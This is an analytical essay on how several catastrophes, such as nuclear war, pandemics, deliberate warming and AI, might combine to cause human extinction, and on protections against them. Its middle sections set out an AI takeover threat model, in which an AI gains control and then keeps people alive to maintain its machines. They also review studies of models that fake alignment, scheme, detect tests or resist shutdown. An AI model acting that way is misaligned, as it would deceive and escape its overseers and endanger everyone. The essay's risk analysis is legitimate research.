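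Aum did not strictly want extinction, because its leader expected to survive. RISE, an environmental group in Chicago in the 1970s, did not want it either. It wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that such a group would not want to make the planet uninhabitable, so its motive rules out some methods. Every part of a combination has to suit the adversary's motive, which narrows the choice further.

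Kallenborn and Ackerman describe three beliefs that could lead a group to seek such destruction. One is that a corrupt world should be destroyed to make way for a better one, though many who believe this expect a chosen few to survive. Another is that nature should be saved from humans. The third, strong negative utilitarianism, holds that reducing suffering matters above all, which could seem to justify ending human life. They knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted this last belief.

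They consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity. But one person could hardly do so alone, and the members of a group would usually all have to share the aim. Far fewer ideologies could persuade a whole group than a single person. Combining methods makes recruitment harder still because it requires more kinds of expertise. The difficulty of recruiting might not hold back an AI, which could perhaps run many copies of itself with the same objective.

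Kallenborn and Ackerman judge it extremely unlikely that terrorism will destroy humanity in the near to medium term. A direct attack would take extraordinary ability. Sabotaging a protective measure, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid, would take much less, but it would cause extinction only if a large asteroid were already approaching. RAND's second claim involves the same trade-off between skill and luck, since a natural catastrophe kills the survivors whom the adversary could not reach.

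The two researchers acknowledge that the record of failed attempts is a biased sample, because nobody would be left to study a successful one. They also quote the Irish Republican Army's maxim that its targets had to be lucky all the time, while it had to be lucky only once. The maxim applies when an adversary has backups or can try repeatedly, but not when every part of the plan has to work, because the adversary then needs luck with each part.

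### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory would probably object that these calculations describe the wrong kind of adversary, since it expects an AI to take control first. When the organisation posted its essay on the forum LessWrong, one reader complained that this argument "moves the goalpost", because RAND had deliberately studied only techniques that could cause extinction. The reply was that control makes killing everyone easier, as many genocides have shown, and that an AI in control would have billions of years to do it.

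If an AI did gain such control, it would have three of RAND's four capabilities or no longer need them. It would already command the factories. It would not need to hide, because people could not stop it, and it could keep some of them alive to maintain its machines until it had replacements. The only open question would be whether it had the fourth, the objective of causing extinction. The number of methods it used would also hardly matter, because nobody would be free to enforce quarantines or treaties.

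But taking control is itself a necessary part. The chance of extinction by this route is

P(control) × P(extinction, given control)

If an AI had a 5 percent chance of taking lasting control and a 20 percent chance of then causing extinction (both invented numbers), the chance of extinction by this route would be 1 percent. The Existential Risk Observatory gives good reasons to think that an AI in control could cause extinction if it wanted to. Its case that an AI could take control is weaker. Its comparison with the Netherlands in 1940 counts the deaths from the bombing of Rotterdam but leaves out the army that was already invading. The occupation also ended after five years because other countries were still fighting. An AI would have to overcome every such country before it could rule the whole world unopposed.

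Loss of control also need not end in extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a definition in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The paper notes that even when it is impossible, the result will not always be extinction or catastrophe. Humanity might live on in a dystopia, or with no say in its own future.

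Another RAND team has studied loss of control. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) is a 61-page report on how to prepare for it. Vermeer's team asked a narrower question, and the Observatory's objection does not refute its answer that killing everyone directly would be very hard. For combined threats, the objection means that the calculations about detection and necessary parts apply only while other people can still oppose the adversary.

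### Where AI systems stand in 2026

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest review of the evidence in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts. They conclude that current systems lack the capabilities to cause a loss of control, but are improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, states the same conclusion, but also describes growing evidence of abilities that could undermine control. In September, Axios reported that an AI doomsday is not yet possible.

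The later two assessments both cite the review by Bengio and colleagues, so the three are not independent. That review covers evidence published before December 2025, which is old for a field that changes within months. Axios also mentioned recent cases in which AI agents, systems that act with little supervision, behaved maliciously on their own. According to the same article, an AI would still have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

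Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the quality of the evidence from 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to a loss of control. Three of the authors judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered the property's full scope, and whether its results would hold outside the experiment. They concluded that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability.

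On the objective, Axios reports that experts generally agree today's chatbots are not plotting to end the world. Uuk and colleagues found weak evidence for self-preservation and for goal misgeneralisation, in which a system pursues a different goal from the one its developers intended. They still take both seriously because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to gather resources and resist interference. Neither property means that a system wants humanity dead. However, a person who did want that might try to give an AI the same objective, so the AI would not have to develop it itself.

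The evidence on control over physical systems is mixed. In one competition described by Bengio and colleagues, an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and criminals already use AI in cyberattacks. But at the end of 2025, leading systems still had trouble reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in longer tasks. Bengio's team also found it difficult to assess how much material obstacles still hinder people who seek biological or chemical weapons. That uncertainty matters because RAND's barriers are largely material.

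AI systems have made more visible progress in persuasion and deception. In experiments reviewed by Bengio and colleagues, AI-written text could change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written text, though AI was not yet widely used for manipulation in the real world. Uuk and colleagues rated both persuasion and strategic deception weakly plausible. Of the eight properties, deception had the broadest evidence, including several demonstrations of models that pretended to share their developers' aims or schemed against instructions. It is unclear whether these models were pursuing a goal or repeating patterns prompted by the artificial test.

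The two reviews seem to disagree about whether models can detect when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers could miss dangerous abilities before release. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, a broader property that includes a model's knowledge of itself, as weakly implausible. Of their eight ratings, this one depended most on how strictly they scored the studies, and generous scoring could have reversed it. One difficulty is that a model may answer questions about itself correctly because it has memorised the answers.

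There is least evidence about whether an AI could work without human maintainers. The closest property in the review by Uuk and colleagues is autonomous replication, an AI's ability to copy itself without help. They called the evidence for it speculative because the only two studies disagreed. A system that could copy itself reliably would still need people to run the power stations and replace broken chips, and none of the eight properties covers that. Of RAND's four capabilities, this one appears to be the furthest away.

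Uuk and colleagues covered models available up to mid-2025, which they describe as a generation behind the newest. They chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking results, and still found no more than weak support. But no study matched real conditions closely enough for its results to transfer reliably, and responsible researchers may never be able to run a realistic test of the most dangerous abilities. Uuk and colleagues also rated each property separately and did not model how the properties might work together, so their ratings cannot show whether one system is likely to have several of these abilities at once. In the example of the three necessary parts, whether the parts occurred together determined whether the result was 0.1 percent or 10 percent.

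## Why combined scenarios resist detailed analysis

RAND's team reached a separate conclusion about each of its three threats, though it noted that an adversary might combine them. According to *global systemic risk*, a web page of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, researchers also typically study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately, even though the drivers of these risks can interact.

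Besides habit, a lack of evidence discourages detailed analysis of combined scenarios, and it is already a serious obstacle for single hazards. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), an earlier RAND study for the US government, covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The team, which included Lathrop and Moon from the 2025 study, decided against making probabilities their main result because the evidence was often too thin and the hazards arise from processes too different to compare on one scale. Anyone who analyses a combination needs the same missing numbers and also has to know how the threats affect each other.

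### Counting the combinations

Each of n threats can be part of a scenario or not, which gives 2^n possible selections. One of these contains no threat and n contain only one, so the number of combinations is

2^n − n − 1

RAND's three threats can be combined in four ways, the six hazards in the 2024 assessment in 57, and ten threats in 1,013. If each of RAND's three threats can be mild, moderate or severe, the four combinations become 54, and if the order of the threats also matters, there are 216. The time between disasters matters too, because people may still have stored food if the second comes after a month, but probably won't if it comes after two years.

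An analyst could settle all 1,013 combinations with one check. If some people are out of reach of all ten threats at once, they are also out of reach of any smaller selection. This shortcut fails when threats weaken each other. For example, greenhouse warming might make a nuclear winter less cold, so leaving out the warming could make the scenario worse.

It is hard to say anything reliable about even a single pair of threats. The number of combinations can't be the main obstacle for RAND's team, because their three threats form only four, and the team could have listed them all.

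### Missing joint probabilities

Describing how often n threats occur, alone and together, requires 2^n − 1 separate probabilities. Studies of single threats supply at most n of these, and the probability of each combination of two or more threats is missing. For three threats, an analyst needs seven probabilities and has at most three.

The probabilities of individual threats limit how likely a combination can be. If threat A has a 1 percent chance of occurring in a decade and threat B has a 2 percent chance, the chance that both occur is between zero and 1 percent. An analyst who assumes the threats are independent would multiply the two and get 0.02 percent, but the true figure could be as much as 50 times that.

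Multiplying probabilities is reasonable for some natural hazards. Willis and colleagues estimate that a supereruption happens about once in 15,000 years and that an asteroid about three kilometres across hits the Earth about once in ten million years. The two are independent, so both should happen in the same year about once in 150 billion years. However, the team found estimates of the probability of nuclear war this century that range from negligible to more than 80 percent, so no calculation that includes this probability can be precise.

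Better data may never exist, because humans have not gone extinct before. The fact that we are still here tells us very little about modern threats. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years, and if the annual chance of a combined extinction involving them were p, the chance of getting through those years would be

(1 − p)^81

If the annual risk of extinction were 3.6 percent, the chance of the observed record of survival would still be about 5 percent, so by the usual statistical standard the record rules out only higher risks. This upper limit is nearly useless, because an annual risk of 3.6 percent would make extinction almost certain within a century. The same kind of calculation gave a much lower limit for natural extinction because it could draw on 200,000 years of survival. But Seth Baum has cautioned that such estimates leave out how natural threats would interact with the fragile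 systems people depend on today.

### Models built for a working society

Analysts who have no past cases usually turn to models. Specialists model climate, disease, food and the economy separately, and in each model they hold the other subjects fixed. The famine study by Xia's team, for example, did not include any effect of hunger on later harvests, although hungry farmers would plant less the following year.

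A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Let x be the first loss of food production, and let g be the further loss that each unit of loss causes. The total loss is then

x + gx + g²x + … = x / (1 − g)

as long as g is below 1. Suppose an invented country first loses 10 percent of its food production. If nothing feeds back, the loss stays at 10 percent. It grows to 20 percent if g is 0.5, to 50 percent if g is 0.8, and to 100 percent if g is 0.9. A small error in g can therefore make the difference between half the food and none. People may also respond to a loss by working to make it good, in which case g is negative. At −0.5, the total loss is only 6.7 percent.

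Researchers estimate the relationships in their models using data from a functioning society. They know what crops yield when fertiliser arrives on time, and how many people someone meets on a day when schools and offices are open. A disease model that uses these contact rates could be accurate for the first weeks of a pandemic and badly wrong once transport has stopped. Checking a crop model against the last century's harvests doesn't help much, because farm labour and fuel were available in all of those years.

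Willis and colleagues mostly limited their assessments to direct effects, though they acknowledged that indirect effects also deserve attention. This limit is sensible for single hazards, but when hazards are combined, much of their interaction happens through indirect effects such as hunger and broken supply chains. Willis and colleagues had medium confidence in their understanding of how people recover from a catastrophe, but low confidence in their understanding of how a disaster would lead to the collapse of civilisation or to extinction. They added that low confidence does not mean low probability.

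### An adversary who adapts

Adversaries respond to what other people do, so their past attacks are a weaker guide to future ones than past volcanic eruptions are to future eruptions. In 2008, a committee of the US National Research Council criticised the government's assessment of bioterrorism partly because it gave terrorists' choices fixed probabilities instead of treating terrorists as intelligent opponents.

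Suppose harm can arrive by route 1 or route 2, each with a 10 percent chance of causing harm, and a new protection cuts the chance on route 1 to 1 percent. A natural hazard that takes each route equally often now causes harm 5.5 percent of the time. An adversary who knows about the protection takes route 2 and still succeeds 10 percent of the time. An analyst who estimated the risk from the adversary using natural frequencies would wrongly conclude that the protection had nearly halved it.

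With several threats, the adversary can also choose which to combine and when. The average over all combinations is then a poor guide, because a well-informed adversary would avoid the ineffective ones. But the adversary lacks the same data the analyst lacks, and it can't test the combinations in advance. Assuming that it always chooses correctly therefore gives an upper limit on the danger, not a forecast. Physical limits are easier to assess because they hold whatever the adversary prefers, which is a good argument for RAND's decision to ask what is possible instead of what is likely.

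### What researchers can safely publish

An analyst who worked out which combination is most dangerous would have done part of the adversary's planning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" in 2011 for the risk that true information causes harm or helps someone cause it. Combined scenarios are particularly hard to analyze safely because every fact in an analysis may already be public and harmless, and become dangerous only when put together with the others.

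Each researcher who holds such an analysis also has to judge whether it is safe to publish, and one mistake is enough. If ten researchers each have a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe, independently of the others, the chance that at least one publishes is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40 percent

Bostrom and two colleagues called this problem the unilateralist's curse. It suggests that researchers should decide together, or at least ask what others have decided and why.

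Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find, which is already a problem with the Los Alamos results on soot. Willis and colleagues used only unclassified, non-sensitive literature, so anyone can check their sources, but their assessment leaves out whatever governments keep secret. Researchers can also publish their general method and conclusions and show the details only to a few trusted reviewers, but then everyone else has to rely on those reviewers' judgment.

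### The Stanford cascade model

Researchers at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative have nevertheless tried to quantify combined disasters. In *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio, and financial markets by 2075* (2024), they asked how many catastrophes it would take to put the world on a path to extinction. They began with five stories set between 2025 and 2075, about a climate disaster, a world war, runaway AI, escaped synthetic organisms, and a long boom that ends in collapse.

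The researchers turned these stories into curves for 19 indicators, including economic output and trade. They had hoped to use 64, but could not find good enough data for many. They projected each indicator to 2075 from past records, most of them 10 to 50 years long, and then changed its annual growth rate to reflect the events in the story. A "high" impact changed the growth rate by 50 percent and a "medium" one by 30 percent. This usually meant slower growth rather than decline. The researchers assumed that the effects of each crisis lasted about ten years, based on the Great Depression of the 1930s.

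The modelled economy eventually recovered from a single catastrophe, usually within 25 years. Five stories have 26 combinations, and the researchers modelled three mixtures of two stories, one of them with an added crisis of government. They also modelled a "monster scenario" with every calamity from all five. In these scenarios, they made growth negative and allowed almost no rebound before 2075. For the monster scenario, they also multiplied the damage by between 1.1 and 1.3. The economy no longer recovered, and they concluded that with a modest interaction, three to five catastrophes together would lead towards extinction through economic decline alone.

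This conclusion depends heavily on the researchers' assumptions. A hypothetical economy that falls from 100 to 50 and then grows by 3 percent a year is back at 100 after about 24 years. Three such halvings leave it at 12.5, and recovery at the same growth rate takes about 70 years. If it shrinks by 1 percent a year after the shock, it never recovers, even from a single halving. More disasters make recovery take longer, but whether the economy recovers at all depends on its growth rate afterwards. The Stanford researchers assumed that there would be no rebound after combined disasters, so their model shows what would follow from that assumption but is not evidence for it.

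The paper also gives three different answers to its main question. The summary gives three to five catastrophes, and the conclusion gives two or more. In the discussion, severe effects began at five to seven if two catastrophes together simply did twice the damage. These answers can be partly reconciled, because the number falls as the assumed interaction between catastrophes gets stronger. But that assumption can move the answer from seven to two, so it affects the answer more than anything the researchers measured.

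A larger problem for studying extinction is that the model doesn't count deaths. In the climate story, the population has fallen to 20 percent of its 2025 level and is heading towards zero, yet economic output in the model recovers by 2075. Output could also collapse while some people survive, because those who live on what they grow contribute little to it and might not need the wider economy. In the monster scenario and one of the other mixtures, isolated indigenous communities survive largely unharmed, so humanity would go extinct only if they later died out. The researchers say they did not follow any scenario all the way to extinction, and they want later studies to model mortality.

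None of the five stories depends on an adversary that wants everyone dead, so the study does not test RAND's claim about combined methods. It is more useful for showing how much the results depend on the assumed interaction.

### A framework for the whole system

In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (2025), Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues offer a conceptual framework instead of a numerical model. They argue that much of the risk of global catastrophe comes from hazards and vulnerabilities that arise within the global system, meaning the worldwide network of economic, political and cultural relations and the materials that flow through it. A hazard is something that can do harm, and vulnerability determines how much harm it does. For example, losing one port would be a nuisance for a hypothetical country that imports grain through ten, but it could cause a famine if the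 country had already closed the other nine to save money.

Feedbacks are central to the framework. Some are destabilising, like the positive values of g in the food example, and others are stabilising, like the negative ones. Separate models tend to miss both kinds, so the framework gives analysts a good idea where to look for missing links. It doesn't measure how strong those links are, so it can't be used to determine whether two particular threats would together cause extinction.

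A theory of how the global system fails is better suited to explaining how billions might die than how the last few thousand would. Arnscheidt and colleagues use the death of a tenth of humanity as a rough marker of global catastrophe, which would leave more than seven billion people alive. They also describe the global system as something that most people, though not all, live in and rely on. The few who don't are among the most likely survivors of a combined scenario, and the theory explains less about what would happen to them.

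### What forecasting tournaments ask

Another approach is to ask people for their best guess. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the median superforecaster at 1 percent. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The Institute also asked about nuclear weapons, natural pathogens and engineered pathogens, each as a separate cause.

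Subtracting the median estimate for each separate cause from the median estimate of total risk doesn't give the risk from combinations, because medians don't add up the way one forecaster's estimates do. If three forecasters consider only threats A and B, and all think that a combination is impossible, the median of their totals can still be higher than the sum of their medians for A and B.

| Forecaster | Extinction from A | Extinction from B | Total |
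|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 percent | 0 percent | 5 percent |
| Second | 0 percent | 5 percent | 5 percent |
| Third | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Median | 0 percent | 0 percent | 5 percent |

The remainder is 5 percent, although nobody in the group believes in a combined scenario. Questions about single causes also leave it unclear where to count a combined extinction. If forecasters count it under both causes, the sum of their answers is too high, and if they count it under neither, the sum leaves it out.

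A tournament could ask about combinations directly, such as how likely the survivors of one disaster would be to survive another. The answers would still be hard to check, because nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction. Willis and colleagues doubt that even a carefully structured survey of experts would produce reliable probabilities for very new or poorly understood risks. The gap between 6 percent and 1 percent suggests they are right, particularly because the two groups had months to persuade each other.

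### What an assessor can still do

An assessor who can't estimate a probability may still be able to set an upper limit on it. Suppose a plan works only if parts A and B both succeed and the survivors then die out. If the assessor can show that B has at most a 2 percent chance of success, the whole plan has at most a 2 percent chance. This holds regardless of A's chance of success or how closely A and B are linked, so the assessor can concentrate on the part with the best evidence.

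The same approach works for survivors. In a hypothetical world of 1,000 villages, 40 would escape threat A and 30 would escape threat B, so between zero and 30 would escape both. If the assessor can confirm that 12 villages are out of reach of both threats, even when they occur together, the lower limit rises to 12. With 500 people in each village, at least 6,000 people would survive. That is above Rodriguez's genetic minimum of 100 to 1,000 but below the 8,000 to 80,000 where she expects extinction to become more likely than not. The limit therefore rules out immediate extinction but not later extinction.

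Willis and colleagues recommend using storylines to find out which steps can be limited in this way. A storyline describes how a disaster would unfold and separates the well-understood steps from the poorly understood ones. Tonn and MacGregor's narrative of decline could be used to build one. An assessor can also use a storyline to stress-test existing protections by asking at each step whether they would still work.

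Where a link remains unknown, the assessor can try many values for it and see which ones change the answer. Steven Bankes, then at RAND, called this exploratory modelling in 1993. The table uses the earlier formula to show how many of 8.2 billion people would survive two hypothetical threats if some people were out of reach of both.

| Share out of reach of both | Each threat kills 99 percent of the rest | Each threat kills 99.9 percent of the rest |
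|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 820,000 | 8,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6 million | 828,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.0 million | 8.2 million |

The higher death rate cuts the number of survivors by 99 percent if nobody is out of reach, but by only about 9 percent if one person in a thousand is. An assessor who started from the top row and varied only the death rates would conclude that only lethality matters, and might never examine the share of people out of reach, which matters more. It is therefore better to vary several assumptions together. If the Stanford researchers had presented their different thresholds in a table like this, readers could have seen at once which assumption produced which number.

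The result should be a range, with the assumptions behind each end explained. Suppose a plan has three necessary parts, and the chance of success for each can only be estimated as between 1 and 10 percent. If the parts are independent, the chance that all three work is between 0.0001 and 0.1 percent. If success in one part is fully linked to success in the others, the chance could be as high as 10 percent. A single figure from the middle of this range would hide the main disagreement, which is whether an adversary that can do one part can probably do the others. Evidence that the skills are unrelated would lower the top of the range from 10 to 0.1 percent, even if the estimates for each part stayed the same.

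## Choosing protections that work against several threats

Governments have to choose protections before anyone can say which combination of threats is likely. Vermeer ended his Scientific American article with measures he thought would lower the risk of extinction whether or not AI was the cause: fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the gases that heat the planet most, and better pandemic surveillance. He also recommended research on AI safety. These measures are sensible, but apart from AI safety research, each deals mainly with a single threat, and none is mainly about helping survivors of a catastrophe.

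### Three layers of defence

In 2020, Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, sorted protections by the stage at which they stop a disaster.

- Prevention makes it less likely that a catastrophe happens at all.
- Response keeps a catastrophe from growing into a global one. It includes preparations that limit the damage, even if people make them years ahead.
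- Resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. It depends on people living far apart, some of them cut off for months at a time or with several years' worth of stored food.

A threat has to get through all three layers to cause extinction, so the probability p that it does is

p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that prevention fails, g the chance that response then fails, and e the chance that resilience then fails too. With invented values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05, p is 0.001.

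Suppose an unrelated catastrophe has already struck and doubled both the chance that response fails and the chance that resilience fails. The risk from the second threat is now 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1, or 0.004, which is four times as high even though the threat is no more frequent. If the other catastrophe had a one in four chance of coming first, the average risk would be 0.00175, but an assessor who studied the second threat alone would still report 0.001.

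Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two global catastrophes in short succession might cause extinction where neither would alone. They give a smaller-scale example, the collision of two planes on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, which is the deadliest accident in aviation. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted planes to Tenerife, which became so crowded that planes lost their normal protection of separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

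The formula from Cotton-Barratt and colleagues does not account for how the layers affect each other. In their example, travel restrictions during a pandemic might slow research on a treatment, which would weaken resilience, but could also make it harder for an adversary to reach everyone. An adversary is a particular problem for resilience because it can anticipate how people plan to survive.

### Where extra money helps most

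Halving any of the three probabilities halves p, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend comparing relative changes instead of absolute ones. In the invented example, lowering e by 0.025 halves it and reduces p to 0.0005, while lowering c by the same amount reduces p by only a quarter.

A probability close to 1 is usually hard to halve. A large asteroid impact would cause global damage almost at once and leave little time to respond, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food. For the three threats in RAND's study, the same reasoning leads to different priorities. Vermeer expects deliberate warming to leave no habitable place, and the gases last for hundreds or thousands of years, so resilience could do little and the money should go towards stopping the release. In a nuclear war, a few people can set off enormous damage, leaving few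 opportunities to respond once it has begun, so preventing the war and feeding the survivors look more promising. A pandemic grows step by step, so prevention, response and resilience can all help.

Each layer also gets more expensive to improve once people have taken the cheap steps, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently large budget should be divided among all three. A small budget might run out before spending on a second layer becomes better value.

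Combined scenarios add another consideration, which is whether protections fail together. Suppose protection X fails 5 percent of the time, but always fails if another catastrophe has already struck, perhaps because it needs electricity. Protection Y fails 20 percent of the time whatever has happened before. Tested against a single threat, X is four times as reliable. But if there is a 20 percent chance that another catastrophe comes first, X fails

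0.8 × 5 percent + 0.2 × 100 percent = 24 percent

of the time, which is worse than Y. Having both is better still, because Y may work when X does not. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make a similar point when they advise against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer.

Prevention may still deserve most of the money. With the invented values above, only one catastrophe in a hundred ends in extinction. Halving c also prevents half of the other ninety-nine and the deaths they would have caused, whereas halving e only makes extinction less likely once a catastrophe has happened. Somebody who cares only about extinction should therefore spend more on resilience than somebody who also wants to save lives in smaller disasters, as nearly everyone does. Preventing a first catastrophe also leaves the later layers intact for the next threat. The main argument against favoring prevention is that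 it has to target particular threats, and an adversary may choose one that nobody has prepared for, while a store of food helps regardless of what destroyed the harvest.

### Fewer nuclear weapons

Smaller arsenals limit how bad a nuclear war can get. Under the definitions above, this counts mostly as response, since having fewer warheads does not in itself make a war less likely. In the famine study by Xia's team, far fewer people starved after the smaller wars. A smaller war would leave more places able to grow food, which would also help a community that had closed its borders against a pandemic and could not import anything. Scientists disagree about how much soot a war would produce, but they do not dispute that fewer burning cities would produce less.

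The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that the world had about 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles for potential use, and Russia and the United States owned 83 percent of those. The total has fallen since the Cold War because the two countries have dismantled retired warheads faster than new ones have entered service, but the institute expects it to start rising in the coming years. The danger of famine depends more on the number of usable warheads than on the total, and dismantling retired warheads doesn't reduce that number.

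The last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals, New START, ended in February 2026. It had allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. The two limits totaled 3,100 warheads, fewer than the 4,400 in the largest famine scenario but more than the 2,000 in the National Academies' large scenario, so the treaty did not rule out a catastrophic war. But it kept both sides from adding to their deployed forces and gave each some idea of what the other had.

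When New START expired, the Kremlin said both Russia and the United States saw a need to start new talks as soon as possible. By December there were still no negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). President Trump had turned down a Russian offer to keep to the old limits temporarily, and he wants China to join any new treaty. China refuses, saying its arsenal is much smaller. SIPRI puts it at around 620 warheads, and even 1,000 by 2030 would be about a quarter of Russia's or the United States' current stockpile.

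The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms control talks. Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, called the result useful but far from sufficient. The same three countries, with France and Britain, made the same statement in 2022, and the five have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. Kimball wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces while Russia and the United States negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would only keep the worst possible nuclear war from getting worse, but it would be easier to agree on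 than cuts.

Supporters of nuclear deterrence object that large arsenals prevent wars. If cutting an arsenal halved g but doubled c, the chance of extinction would stay the same. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, thinks that relying more on nuclear weapons increases the risk, and he cites the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan as a challenge to the logic of deterrence. Nuclear weapons did not stop the two countries from fighting, but supporters of deterrence can point out that both took steps to avoid escalation.

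### Limits on potent greenhouse gases

Treaty limits on industrial gases work against deliberate warming and also slow ordinary warming, but they offer no direct protection against war or disease. The best evidence that such limits work is the Montreal Protocol, which every country has joined and which has ended nearly all production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 extended it to a family of refrigerants that do not harm ozone but trap a great deal of heat. More than 160 parties have ratified the amendment, and scientists expect it to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100.

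These results come from companies and governments that mostly wanted to comply or could be persuaded to. An adversary would not want to comply, so against deliberate warming the treaties would help mainly by making unexplained production illegal and giving other countries a reason to investigate. Atmospheric monitoring shows them when to start, as it did with CFC-11. They would need to act quickly, because any gas emitted before they stop the release would stay in the air for centuries.

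Much of this monitoring depends on the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), where Stephen Montzka's team noticed the extra CFC-11. Grist's *What federal cuts to science funding could mean for the Great Lakes* reports that the White House asked Congress to cut NOAA's 2027 budget by $1.3 billion, about a third, as part of an effort to end climate research. The House Appropriations Committee rejected most of the cut, but its bill would still give NOAA $300 million less than the previous year. Gerard (2026), in *Senate releases draft of bill and associated documents to fund federal weather*, reports that the Senate's November draft keeps funding about level or slightly higher and rejects, for a second time, a plan to abolish NOAA's research office, which includes the gas-monitoring laboratory.

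In mid-November the outlook for monitoring was therefore better than the White House request suggested. But Congress had not finished the budget, and individual laboratories could still lose money even if NOAA's total stayed level. Jennifer Boehme, who runs a network of sensors on the Great Lakes, told Grist that each lapse in funding makes the next one worse and that rebuilding can take years. Interruptions would probably do lasting damage to gas measurements too, since Montzka's team could recognise a slower decline only because it had an unbroken record from the years before.

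### Disease surveillance and DNA screening

Disease surveillance works against both natural and deliberate pandemics, and after a nuclear war it could help to control infections among hungry and displaced people. It is most valuable early, because if infections double every five days, responders who start 30 days sooner have one sixty-fourth as many cases to deal with. In 2003, health authorities ended the first SARS epidemic by finding and isolating the sick, after about 8,000 known cases and nearly 800 deaths.

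An early warning also gives remote communities time to close themselves off, as a few did in 1918. Surveillance therefore supports resilience even if the response fails everywhere else. This second benefit matters most in a combined scenario, because it doesn't depend on working hospitals or vaccine factories, as long as the warning arrives before communications break down.

In May 2025, the World Health Assembly adopted a pandemic agreement that the WHO describes as legally binding and the first of its kind. It is not yet in force. Countries still have to finish an annex on how they share pathogens and their genetic sequences, and what they receive in return, such as vaccines, tests and treatments. Deutschlandfunk's *Ebola-Epidemie im Kongo* (2026) explains that countries cannot ratify the agreement until they settle this annex. After that, 60 countries must ratify it before it takes effect.

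The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that the negotiating countries still aim to have the annex ready for the Assembly in May 2027. The French site Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds, in January, February and March, and quotes the Brazilian co-chair as saying that both sides of the bargain had made significant progress. Even on this schedule, the agreement could hardly take effect before the second half of 2027. Many countries already share samples and data, but without the obligations that the annex would create.

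Screening synthetic DNA orders is a preventive measure. Companies that make DNA for laboratories check each order and the customer's identity before shipping. This protects only against engineered pathogens, but it applies whether the adversary is a person or an AI that needs a supplier. The evidence for it is indirect because nobody can count the attacks it has deterred. A group of leading companies has screened orders voluntarily since 2009. The US government published a framework in 2024 that tied research funding to screening, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The European Commission proposed its own rules in December 2025.

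### Food without sunlight or factories

Food reserves and alternative foods help against any threat that ruins harvests or trade. They can't prevent a war or cure a disease, but many combined scenarios involve hunger. David Denkenberger and Joshua Pearce argued in 2014 that humanity could feed itself through several years of darkness if it prepared. In 2024, Florian Jehn and colleagues modelled seaweed farming after the largest nuclear war in the famine studies. They found that within 9 to 14 months it could produce the equivalent of 45 percent of humanity's food demand. Its iodine limits how much seaweed people can eat, so much of the harvest would have to go to animals or fuel.

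Bacteria that feed on hydrogen can be turned into protein and, unlike seaweed, need no light. Juan García Martínez and colleagues estimated in 2021 that factories built at top speed could supply 3 to 10 percent of the protein the world needs by the end of the first year. These estimates assume that builders, engineers and power stations are still available, which is reasonable after some disasters but not after a pandemic that has killed most people. In that case, the better protection is food that people can grow with hand tools and saved seeds, although this kind of farming would suffer in a nuclear winter. Because factory-made and hand-grown food have different needs, a country that prepares both is less likely to lose everything at once.

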